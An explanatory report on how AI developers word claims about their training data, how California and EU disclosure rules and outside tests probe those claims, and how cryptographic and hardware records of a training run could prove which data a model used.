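A developer that reports "no evidence of" an event is describing the result of a search rather than saying whether the event happened. This wording is fair if the developer also describes the search and what the search could have missed. OpenAI came close to this when it reported "no clear reductions" in how well monitors could read its models' reasoning, and added that it could not "rule out effects which are harder to measure". The evidence supported this wording, though it is less reassuring than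 "no effect".

A speaker who uses the word "material" decides what is too small to mention. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of how four AI companies use AI agents internally, uses similar wording. Its summary states that, except where noted, no further redacted information "was important to our conclusions". METR explains that importance was "a subjective judgment call" and that companies had removed some interesting supporting details that did not count as important. That explanation makes the qualifier honest, because readers know who judged importance and that some details were left out. Setting the threshold before the search would be better, because nobody could then change it to exclude an awkward result.

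The word "intentionally" excludes accidents from the claim, and readers are often worried about accidents. If a badly configured program puts a hospital's notes into a model, the hospital has lost its privacy whether or not anyone intended it. The word also makes the claim about people's states of mind instead of files. Zhao lists what a person understood or intended among the things that cannot be determined even when every record is available. The qualifier is reasonable when the developer also reports the accidents, as in "we did not intend to include these notes, and we found twelve".

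A single sentence can be qualified by knowledge, evidence, intent and amount, as in "To our knowledge, there is no evidence that we intentionally used a material amount of customer data." To refute it, an outsider would need to show that the company knew of evidence, that the evidence concerned a deliberate act and that the amount was large by the company's own standard.

Readers also have to decide how to interpret details that a developer leaves out. In its review of OpenAI's investigation, Redwood Research considers three approaches: assume that the details would support the developer, give no weight to points made without evidence, or assume that the developer chose its evidence to persuade. The third approach seems right when the missing detail would have been easy to provide and safe to publish, such as a date or the number of files searched. It is less fair to a developer that leaves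 out trade secrets.

### Rewriting a vague attestation

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer tells a hospital: "To our knowledge, we do not use material amounts of customer data to train our AI." It could be repaired in this order:

1. Change the tense. "Do not use" describes a habit and sounds like a promise, while "did not use" refers to something that records can settle.
2. Replace "our AI" with one model and the hash of its weights.
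3. Add dates that run from the first collection of data to the last day of training.
4. Replace "customer data" with the notes that this hospital sent.
5. Say whether "use" includes copies, summaries and synthetic text, and whether it includes training runs that the developer discarded.
6. Replace "to our knowledge" with an account of the search, including its gaps.
7. Replace "material amounts" with "any", and list the exceptions.
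8. Say who may check, what finding would make the statement false and what would follow.

The result is longer:

> Apart from three notes that hospital staff sent us as feedback, we did not train Model A (weights hash 91c0…) on any note from Hospital H, or on any filtered copy, summary or synthetic text made from one. This covers all training from 1 October 2025 to 20 May 2026, including runs we discarded. In June we searched every training file for passages of 30 or more words that also appear in the notes. This search would miss summaries and synthetic text, so for those we rely on our storage provider's log of every program that opened the notes. The log is missing for 9 to 11 April. The hospital's auditor may examine the files and the log until June 2029. If anyone finds any other note from Hospital H, or text made from one, in the training files, this statement is false and we will refund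 a year's fees.

The hospital now knows about three notes and a three-day gap, and it has a record the developer did not write. It can also ask the storage provider whether the log is complete.

The new statement is also narrower. It covers only one model, up to 20 May, so it would still be true if the notes went into a different model in July. Zhao's example has the same drawback. The company originally said that a person approves every external email, but the checkable version leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval for a whole batch. A developer could choose a narrow scope to leave out awkward facts. It is safer for the customer or the auditor to propose the scope and for the developer to explain any part it refuses to cover.

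### A checklist

Direct questions can improve on what a developer volunteers. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it sent the company an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that the answers increased its confidence that the test results were not misleading. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI also gave it updated answers to a later questionnaire for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. These answers were still OpenAI's own claims, but a company can't later excuse a false answer to a direct question as an omission.

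Someone who receives an attestation about the past could ask:

- Which exact model does it cover, and between which dates?
- Which activity does it describe, and does that include copies, derived data and abandoned runs?
- Does it claim that something happened, happened in full, never happened or had no effect?
- Who looked, where did they look, and what would they have missed?
- Which records would settle the matter, who wrote them and how long will they exist?
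- Who outside the developer may examine those records, and can that person choose what to check?
- What does each qualifier exclude, and could a number or a list replace it?
- What single discovery would make the statement false?
- What would a false statement cost the developer, or the person who signed it?
- What does the reader care about that the chosen scope leaves out?

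## Training data: what published summaries say and how outsiders test them

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation of a generative AI system's training data on their websites before they make the system available to Californians. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, an unofficial copy of the current text, lists the 12 items the documentation must include. The law exempts systems built only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems that only federal bodies can use.

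The law asks for a "high-level summary". Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that it does not define how detailed such a summary must be. (The developer xAI has sued to block the law as unconstitutional.) OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* deals with all 12 items in fewer than 300 words and names no model or dataset:

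| What the law requires | OpenAI's answer | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the data | Public data, data from partners, users and trainers, synthetic data | A source of some other kind |
| How the data serve the system's purpose | They help it understand "human language and the world" | Nothing realistic |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of one) | OpenAI's own files |
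| Types of data | Text, images, audio, audiovisual content | Data of another type |
| Whether any data are under copyright, trademark or patent | Some "may be protected by copyright" | Nothing |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | It has data "that we partner with third parties to access" | Proof that it had no such partners |
| Whether the data include personal information | Some "may" | Nothing |
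| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Some "may" | Nothing |
| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" | Proof that it did none |
| Period of collection | From about 2018 until now | Earlier collection |
| Date of first use | 2021 | Earlier use |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes | Proof that it used none |

The law requires OpenAI to state whether its datasets include personal information. OpenAI's answer is that they "may include" it, which is true whether they do or not, so the answer has a reliability ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind.

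The dates are easier to test, because OpenAI used to publish more. It released the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and its GPT-3 paper lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), Wikipedia and two collections of books among the training data. That seems to contradict the stated first use in 2021. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI meant only the systems the law covers, but it does not say so.

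The law firm Goodwin's comparison, *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), notes that Anthropic's document goes through the items one by one and explains more. Neither company names specific datasets. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, still refuted one of Anthropic's statements. Anthropic wrote that each model's card gives the collection period for public data. Johnston checked the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model, and found no collection period there.

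Johnston also gave Claude the text of the law and had it write a vague disclosure for an imaginary developer. Some of the phrases were nearly identical to Anthropic's. A sentence that someone could write without access to a company's records is poor evidence about those records, though the similarity doesn't prove that Anthropic wrote its document the same way.

### The European template

The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of training content for every general-purpose model that has entered its market since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027. European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a form with three parts. The developer first identifies the model and gives the amount of each type of data in one of three very broad ranges. It then describes its sources, and finally how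 it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The detail required depends on the source:

- For public datasets, the developer names the large ones and describes the rest.
- For data licensed from rightsholders, it states that it has licences and for which types of content.
- For other private datasets, it gives names only if they are already public.
- For web pages it collected itself, it names its crawlers and lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list fewer.
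- For user data, it says whether it used any and from which products.
- For synthetic data, it names the models that produced the data, if they are on the market.

The Commission asks for little information about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts. That reasoning works for a publisher that sold its archive, but not for a person whose medical history is in a database someone else sold.

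Many developers were slow to publish. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gives that week's count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests on 29 August to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with 46 models still lacking one.

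The group grades each summary with the framework in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), which has 242 measures of qualities such as clarity, completeness and accessibility. OpenAI and Anthropic get C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness on every model graded so far. The small developer Pleias gets A or A+ on both, so the form can be filled in well, at least by a company with less to protect. However, the grades are based only on the documents, and someone reading a summary can see that an answer is missing but usually can't tell if it is false.

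In August the group found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives categories instead, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". Anthropic mentions technical documentation and maths sites, along with "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net", which don't tell website owners whether their sites were crawled. The companies have some excuse, because the main text of the European Commission's notice refers to a "summarised narrative form". But a footnote requires a list of names like "example.com", and the Commission also promises rightsholders a list in its *General FAQ*.

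Both companies name Common Crawl, but not which of its dated editions they used. If they named the edition, a website owner could check whether it included the site's pages, though the developer might have filtered them out. The AI Office won't settle such questions, because it checks whether a company has completed the form properly, not whether a particular work went into training. The Commission only recommends that developers answer rightsholders who ask about domains missing from a summary.

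OpenAI also applies the Astra summary, dated 2 September 2026, to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". For any training after that date, the summary is a prediction or a promise.

### Comparing documents and asking the developer

The easiest check is to compare a developer's own documents. OpenAI gives a crawling period starting in about March 2013 in the Astra summary, but says in its California document that data collection started in about 2018. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so someone else must have collected the earliest pages. OpenAI may have counted pages from an older archive in the Astra summary and only its own collection in the California document.

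Anthropic's two documents describe the size of its training data differently. Johnston quotes the California one as describing "billions of tokens", but the European summary for Claude Opus 5 gives more than 10 trillion, or 10,000 billion, for text alone. "Billions" is technically true, but few readers would guess the real figure from it. Johnston also complained that the California document left out the books Anthropic had bought and scanned. Anthropic disclosed "acquired physical texts" in the European form's section on other sources.

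A comparison can also show that two companies counted the same thing differently. Anthropic says Opus 5 had no audio training data, but it lists speech-to-text models, which turn recordings into text, among its sources of synthetic data. Opus 5 therefore probably learned from speech transcripts, which OpenAI counts as audio.

Asking the developer directly has not worked well. In *My CCPA Dialog With OpenAI* (2023), Breunig describes making a request under California's privacy law, to which OpenAI replied that it had searched its training data for his "verified personal data", although he had never supplied any. He could not tell whether it had searched for "Drew" (the name in its email), searched for "Peter", or not searched at all. NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* reports that researchers at two Californian universities later sent similar requests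 to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and that none of the replies addressed training data. A legal duty to answer copyright holders would help, but Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued against one.

### Testing the model

A model sometimes reproduces its training texts word for word. The tester gives it the opening of an article and checks whether it continues with the original wording. Suppose a model that had never met the article could guess each next word correctly half the time. The chance of its getting 50 words in a row would be

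0.5^50 ≈ 0.0000000000000009

or about one in a thousand trillion. Some words are much easier to guess than others, so the real chance varies, but a long match in an unusual text is strong evidence that the model trained on those words. It is weaker evidence about where they came from, because the model may have seen the article quoted on another site. The tester also has to make sure that the model isn't looking the text up on the web. A failure to reproduce the text means little, since models memorise only a small part of what they train on and developers can block long quotations.

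Membership inference can pick up fainter traces. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training texts. The tester runs a text through the model and calculates its average surprise:

surprise = −(1/n) × sum of log P(each token | the tokens before it)

Here n is the number of tokens. A lower surprise score means the model predicted the text better. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so the tester may subtract the score the same text gets from a second model that cannot have seen it. The tester then flags every text that scores below a chosen threshold.

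Testing whether a text was used in training by scoring how well the model predicts it gives only probabilities, because the scores of used and unused texts overlap. A weather report full of stock phrases is easy to predict even if the model never saw it, while a strange poem that appeared once among 10 trillion tokens may have left almost no trace. A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer texts but misses more of the used ones. To set the threshold, the tester needs texts that the developer is known not to have used. Texts written after training ended meet this requirement, but they mention newer events, so the test may detect when a text was written rather than whether it was used.

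Suppose that a developer used 500 of 10,000 texts, and that a test catches 20% of the used texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Not used | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 195 | 9,805 | 10,000 |

Only 100 of the 195 flagged texts, or 51%, were in the training data. A flag therefore raises the chance that a text was used well above the initial 5%, but still leaves the owner of a flagged text with roughly even odds. An unflagged text still has a 4.1% chance of having been used, so a clean result hardly supports a developer's denial. If the developer had used 5,000 of the texts instead, the same test would correctly flag 1,000 and wrongly flag 50, so 95% of the flags would be right. An outsider normally doesn't know how many of the texts the developer used.

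Testing a whole collection works better than testing a single article. A newspaper that tests 200 articles should expect about two flags if the developer used none of them and about 40 if it used all. If the developer used none, ten or more flags would occur less than once in 20,000 such tests. A newspaper that got that many could be fairly sure that the developer had used some of its articles, though it wouldn't know which. But the calculation assumes that errors on different articles are independent, and a predictable house style could cause false flags across the whole archive.

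Planted marker texts remove much of this uncertainty. A publisher generates 1,000 random sentences, picks one at random, hides it on its web pages and keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the publisher measures how well the model predicts each sentence. If the model was never trained on those pages, the published sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the best predicted, for any model. The publisher knows this false-positive rate because it chose the sentence at random.

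According to Sharma (2026) in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, the main drawbacks of marking data are that the owner has to do it beforehand and that someone can remove the marks. Marking therefore cannot help anyone whose texts a developer has already collected. A developer that discards odd or repeated sentences might remove the marker by accident while keeping the rest of the article.

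A further problem is that testing for private records can expose them. Sharma gives the example of a bank that suspects a company of training on stolen customer records. To prove it, the bank would have to disclose the records, which may break privacy law. A hospital that tested its notes through a developer's online service would be sending the developer the notes it wanted to keep private.

### Inspection and testimony in a lawsuit

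A lawsuit can give outsiders access to the records themselves. In American litigation, each side can demand documents from the other, have experts inspect data and question employees under oath. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company over its use of their books. According to Johnston, the litigation revealed that Anthropic had obtained pirated books from three collections, Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi. The company agreed to destroy them and settled for $1.5 billion.

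Nobody could have learned this from Anthropic's California document. According to the passage Johnston quotes, the training data "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights". That would be true whether a company bought every book it used or downloaded them all from a pirate library. The AI Accountability Lab also found that none of the summaries it reviewed in August mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits. Some of those models may not have used the disputed data. But the California law covers systems released as far back as 2022, so the age of the material is not a good reason to omit it from a California document.

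Inspection has limits too. A download record shows that the company had a file, but only training records can show which models were trained on it. Lawsuits are also slow and expensive, and a settlement ends the questioning. They mostly help people who already have grounds to suspect something. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped Reddit users' comments. Anthropic's summaries don't include the list of crawled domains that might confirm or refute this.

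### Where a yes or no misleads

A developer may not know where its licensed data came from. Anthropic describes its private datasets from third parties only as "covering diverse domains and content types". OpenAI states that it accessed such data "in compliance with applicable laws", but an honest developer would write the same sentence if a supplier had lied to it about the source of the files. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked spreadsheet, reportedly from the data-labelling firm Surge AI, that told gig workers which websites to use and avoid when preparing material for Claude. Anthropic would need the supplier's records to say what those workers copied. A developer in this position could name the supplier and say what the supplier had guaranteed and whether anyone had checked.

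The origins of text generated by other models are harder to trace. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data for Astra, plus unnamed internal and third-party models. If GPT-5.4 learned from a novel and then wrote exercises for Astra, the novel could influence Astra even if none of its sentences appeared in Astra's training files. OpenAI could then truthfully say it had not trained Astra on the novel. Tracing the source would require a summary for each earlier model, and the AI Accountability Lab could not find one for two versions of GPT-5.6. Developers can also label such data as their own. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) counts datasets made with "synthetic distilled data", meaning data drawn from another model's output, among the company's proprietary datasets.

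A developer that deletes a dataset of books can truthfully say "we do not hold these books", but the deletion doesn't change the model's weights, and it destroys the best evidence of which books the developer used. Before deleting the dataset, the developer could give an independent party a list of the titles, the file hashes and the names of the models trained on them. For models from before August 2025, the European Commission allows gaps in the published summary where the information no longer exists or would be unreasonably hard to recover, if the developer states and justifies them.

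The claim "not trained on customer data" has the most exceptions. On the European form, OpenAI answered "No" to whether it had trained Astra on users' interactions with that model, but "Yes" to whether it had used interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. Both answers can be true because the public could not use Astra before its release, but quoting only the "No" would mislead a ChatGPT user. Anthropic answered "Yes" to both questions and added that it may use data from employees' work with internal models.

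ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's privacy policy under which the company still uses feedback and conversations flagged for safety review after a user opts out. Business contracts may have different terms. The European question about user data excludes customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose, so a developer could answer "No" even if it had customised a model with a hospital's notes. The hospital should therefore ask separately about ordinary chats, flagged chats, feedback, customised models and any text generated from them.

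## Training data: proofs built from records of the training run

A developer that denies training on a hospital's notes can support the denial with records of the training run. An auditor can then repeat parts of the training to check whether the recorded run leads to the finished model. The developer has to plan for this, because some records are weak evidence unless it finalized them before training began.

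### What to save, and when

Each training step uses one batch of documents. To repeat a step, an auditor needs the batch, the code, the settings and the weights from just before the step. The auditor also needs the random seed, a number that determines the program's "random" choices, including the starting weights and the order of the documents.

| Record | When to fix it | What goes wrong without it |
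|---|---|---|
| A hash of every document, and one hash of the whole list | Before training | Nobody can show that the dataset on the developer's disks is the one it used |
| Code, settings and software versions | Before training, and at every change | A repeated step may give a different result for innocent reasons |
| The random seed | Before training | The developer could choose a convenient starting point or order afterwards |
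| The documents in each batch | Before or during training | An auditor can't tell which documents belong between two checkpoints |
| Checkpoints, including the training algorithm's own running totals | At regular intervals | An auditor would have to repeat the whole run |
| A dated public entry with the hashes of all these records | The day the developer makes each record | Nobody can show that the developer did not write the records later |

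*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes how a developer can publish such records without making their contents public. The developer encrypts the records so that only the verifier can read them, signs them, and publishes them with a timestamp or in a public ledger. If the dataset is private, the developer publishes only hashes of the documents and hands over the documents when the verifier asks. The hashes have to come first because a dishonest developer could otherwise submit a false record and later invent a dataset to fit it.

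The log can be a hash chain, as in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), where each entry lists the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, the model's test results and a fingerprint of the new weights. An auditor checks that the identifiers match the fingerprint registered at the start, the chain is unbroken, the first and last weights are the right ones, and the recorded results are consistent. These checks would expose later editing, but they don't repeat any of the training, so a developer that had made up a consistent log from the beginning would pass.

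Developers cannot fill some gaps in their records after training. A hash published today cannot show that a file existed during training two years ago. A developer that kept its data and seed but no checkpoints could retrain the model, but this would cost as much as the original run and produce slightly different weights, because chips introduce small calculation errors. Web pages used in training may have since changed or disappeared. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) warns that making training repeatable is difficult, especially for reinforcement learning in which the grader is also a trained model.

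Checkpoints take up the most space. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills 2 terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints fill 2 petabytes, not counting the algorithm's running totals. Developers already save checkpoints during large runs in case something fails, so part of the extra cost is for keeping them.

### Proof-of-learning and its weaknesses

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief who copies the finished weights does not have the checkpoints that led to them. The owner can therefore prove its claim by showing the path:

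1. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings and the hashes of the documents used in each interval. The training between two checkpoints is a segment.
2. The verifier tests whether the first weights look random. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
3. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the result with the developer's.
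4. If the difference is within a set tolerance, the verifier accepts the segment.

The tolerance allows for the small errors that chips introduce. To save computing power, the verifier repeats only some segments of the training run. It chooses those in which the weights changed most, because Jia and colleagues expected false records to contain unusually large jumps. The verifier needs only the documents in those segments. If a developer goes through its data five times and the verifier repeats a random 2% of each pass, it will see about 10% of the documents (1 − 0.98^5).

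Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model. Other researchers soon claimed to have found ways that took less. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) could not reproduce some of these methods and found that a verifier could block the rest by checking shorter segments. But they then made false records that passed under many settings, using a fraction of the computation of the earlier attempts.

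One weakness was the tolerance. Nobody has an exact model of how chip errors affect training, so a tolerance loose enough to accept every honest developer may also accept some dishonest ones. The other was the rule for choosing segments. A developer that knows the verifier will check the largest changes can make sure those are genuine. Fang and colleagues found that a tolerance that varies with the size of each change stopped every attack known at the time. They could not prove it would stop future attacks, and concluded that no one can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

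Even a sound proof-of-learning would not settle a dispute about data, because it only has to be secure against people who want to spend less than the cost of training. A developer that hides its use of customer data has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend more to conceal what went into it.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, took on this harder problem. They call any procedure that convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights a Proof-of-Training-Data. Their own proposal works as follows:

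1. Before training, the developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a number of its choice and hashes the result. This gives the random seed.
2. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the documents and which documents the developer holds back from training for comparison.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints. It later submits a training record that contains the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.
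4. The verifier recalculates the seed and checks that the first weights and the order of the documents follow from it. The last checkpoint must match the finished model.
5. The verifier tests a small sample of documents from every segment to see whether the model had just trained on them.
6. The verifier re-runs the segments that look suspicious, plus some chosen at random, and compares the weights.

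The seed ties the record to one dataset. If the developer removes a hospital's note from the list after training, the list produces a different seed, which gives different starting weights and a different document order, so the remaining documents no longer fit the checkpoints. To hide the removal, the developer would need a second dataset whose own seed led to the same model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* argues informally in an appendix that finding one would be practically impossible for most neural networks, but there are known exceptions, such as single-layer networks.

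The test in step 5 uses the fact that a model briefly overfits to what it has just seen. For a while it predicts those texts better than similar ones it has never met, and then the effect fades. Membership inference, described above, has to work from the finished model, when most of this trace has gone. A verifier with checkpoints can look at the moment when it was strongest:

memorisation = average surprise on held-back texts − surprise on this text

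jump = memorisation after the segment − memorisation before it

Suppose that a model's average surprise on held-back texts falls from 3.00 to 2.99 during a segment, while its surprise on one note falls from 3.01 to 2.90. Memorisation of the note rises from −0.01 to 0.09, a jump of 0.10. One jump proves little, so the verifier takes perhaps 100 documents that the developer says it used in the segment and counts how many have a larger jump than the median document in the whole dataset. If the developer lied, the count should be about 50. The chance of 65 or more would be under 0.2%, so a count that high is good evidence that the model had just trained on most of those documents.

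Choi and colleagues tested models that are tiny by current standards. For their main experiments, they trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also used three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, because Pythia's makers had published the exact order of the training data. The overfitting was clearer in the larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the algorithm makes smaller adjustments.

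| False record | Result |
|---|---|
| Two separate runs presented as one | Caught. The weights jumped at the join, and the model had no trace of the documents that supposedly came before it |
| Checkpoints calculated from other checkpoints instead of trained | Caught. The model's general performance looked normal, but the brief overfitting was missing |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of the listed documents left out | Flagged for re-running, but the test was too imprecise to help with the smallest model |
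| 50% more text of the same kind added to one segment | The overfitting test missed it, but the weights changed unusually far, and re-running the segment confirmed it |
| 5% more data, consisting of computer code, added to one segment | Caught in the same way as the larger addition |
| A modest amount of data added to a few segments | Choi and colleagues expect their tests to miss it |
| Small direct changes to the weights | Choi and colleagues expect their tests to miss them |

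The overfitting test can't detect added documents because the verifier doesn't have them to test. They show up only through their effect on the weights, which is too small to notice if there are few of them. According to Choi and colleagues, the method therefore cannot yet detect copyright violations. It also could not reliably detect a hospital's notes added to the training data.

If the verifier uses 1% of the documents, the tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the training run. They require four sets of predictions on samples of that size, and making predictions takes about a third as much computing as training on the same text (4 × 1% × 1/3). Re-running segments takes additional computing and requires hardware similar to the developer's.

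The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, which current models depend on heavily. The model produces much of its own material during this kind of training, so the developer cannot hash that material in advance. A valid proof for pretraining would not show what the developer later did with users' ratings and conversations.

### Recording every step

The newest work records much more during training so that the verifier has less to do afterwards. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), every training step adds a signed entry to a hash chain. The entry contains fingerprints of the batch, the training algorithm's running totals, and the weights before and after the step. Each entry has to begin where the last one ended, so a developer can't insert a step between two entries without breaking the chain.

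Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so Liu and Sharma multiply the weights by a small set of fixed random vectors and hash the much shorter result. They prove that a change that leaves this result the same almost certainly involves many weights. The system also replays randomly chosen steps during training, and they argue that a replay is likely to reveal such widespread changes.

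The tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, recording made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. At that rate, a 100-day run would take up to 119 days, a delay that a company in a hurry to release a model might well refuse. However, nobody has to repeat the training later.

The speed comes partly from a weaker security assumption. A program on the developer's computers signs the entries, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge, copy or alter this program because its code is scrambled. That may be reasonable for their main intended users, academic researchers who want to show that their results are genuine. A large company with skilled engineers and a lawsuit to avoid would have more ability and more reason to defeat the scrambling. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that uses zero-knowledge proofs instead of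 the scrambled program, but it would be slower.

### How many segments to check

If a share *f* of the segments in a record is false and a verifier re-runs *s* segments chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about

P(catch) = 1 − (1 − f)^s

If 1% of segments are false and a verifier checks 300, the chance of checking at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If one segment in 1,000 is false and the verifier checks 50, the chance is only about 5%. An honest record should pass almost every time, so a pass has a reliability ratio of about 20 in the first case (100% divided by 5%) and only about 1.05 in the second (100% divided by 95%), where it should barely change anyone's mind.

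The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The verifier chooses at random, and only after the developer can no longer change the record. Proof-of-learning failed partly because developers could predict the choice.
- Re-running a false segment always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, the verifier should halve *f*, and the 95% falls to 78%.
- The run has many more segments than the verifier checks. In a run of only 1,000 segments with one false, a verifier who never picks the same segment twice would have to check 950 of them to reach 95%, which means repeating almost the whole run.
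- The false share refers to segments, not documents. A segment with one undeclared document is false, but the difference it makes to the weights may be well within the tolerance.

The amount of training an auditor has to repeat depends on the length of the segments. In a run with 1,000 segments, checking 300 means repeating 30% of the training. Saving checkpoints 100 times as often would give 100,000 segments, and 300 checks would repeat only 0.3%. But the checkpoints of the trillion-weight model would then fill 200 petabytes instead of 2. The developer and auditor therefore need to agree on the interval between checkpoints before training starts.

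The same formula applies to a system that replays steps during training. If it replays each step with 1% probability, replays alone would have about a 95% chance of exposing a developer that falsified 300 steps, and a 1% chance of exposing one that falsified a single step.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Re-running segments requires the developer to show the verifier its data and weights, but a zero-knowledge proof does not. The developer publishes short fingerprints of the weights and data, which it cannot change afterwards. It then rewrites the training calculation as a very long list of equations and produces a short proof that it knows values that satisfy all of them. The verifier checks the proof, often in under a second, without seeing the values. If the proof covers every step, the verifier doesn't need to sample steps or allow for chip errors.

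The hard part is making the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives two main reasons. First, AI chips are fast because they do approximate arithmetic on short numbers, while these proofs need exact arithmetic, often on very long numbers. Second, the proof has to cover every intermediate value in the calculation. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, those values total about 2.9 terabytes, and they fit on one chip only because the program handles one layer of the network at a time.

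| What the proof covers | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| One step of full training | VGG-11, an image-recognition network | About 15 minutes |
| One step of full training, in a newer system | 10 million weights | Under a second |
| One step of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds |
| The finished model's score on a text of 512 tokens | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the operations measured |

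The resource figures come from different hardware and security settings, so they give only a rough idea. The figures for full training are from earlier systems, as quoted in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and by Liu and Sharma.

The 13-billion figure for fine-tuning may overstate progress, because the method trains only a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Even so, proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as performing it, according to Xia and colleagues. Proving 10,000 steps at 249 seconds each would take one chip 29 days. If the same ratio applied to a 30-day pretraining run, the proof would take about 80 years on the same hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore realistic for a hospital that wants to check a short fine-tuning job, but not yet for checking the training of a large model from scratch.

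Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by having the developer prove only how well the finished model predicts texts an auditor chooses. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so it can't adjust the model to do well on them. The paper's title calls this a "proof of training", but the proof gives no evidence of which data the developer used. An auditor could choose a hospital's notes and check whether the model predicts them unusually well. This would be membership inference with a proven score, and the scores for used and unused texts would still overlap as usual. The auditor would also have to send the notes to the developer.

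Even a proof of every training step can't show that the dataset is what the developer says it is. The developer can prove that it trained on a file with a certain hash, but someone still has to examine the file. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". It points to protocols that could help by proving statistical properties of a dataset without revealing individual examples. These might suit a claim about the mix of languages, but they can't show that a particular note is absent.

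### Trusted execution environments

Trusted execution environments, the isolated hardware introduced earlier, offer a faster alternative. Ideally, a developer would train the whole model inside one and publish the environment's signed report with the hashes of the data, the code and the final weights. Even the computer's owner should be unable to interfere with the training. But customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer rather than mathematics. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that such systems can show where data came from but not that it is correct.

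Large models do not fit. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, explain that training needs far more memory than one such environment provides and spreads over many chips, some of which have no trusted mode. They propose training at full speed on ordinary chips and using the trusted environment only for checks:

1. During training, the company divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few steps. It stores the values at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer.
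2. After training, the customer picks some blocks at random.
3. The trusted environment loads the stored values for those blocks, checks them against the hashes and repeats the calculation.
4. The customer receives the verdict but never sees the weights.

Small blocks need little memory, and the sampling formula gives the chance of catching a false block. Jin and colleagues tested the design on several open models and reported little slowdown during training. The design suits a hospital that pays a company to fine-tune a model on its notes and wants to check that the company did the job as agreed. It would not reveal whether the company also copied the notes and used them for something else.

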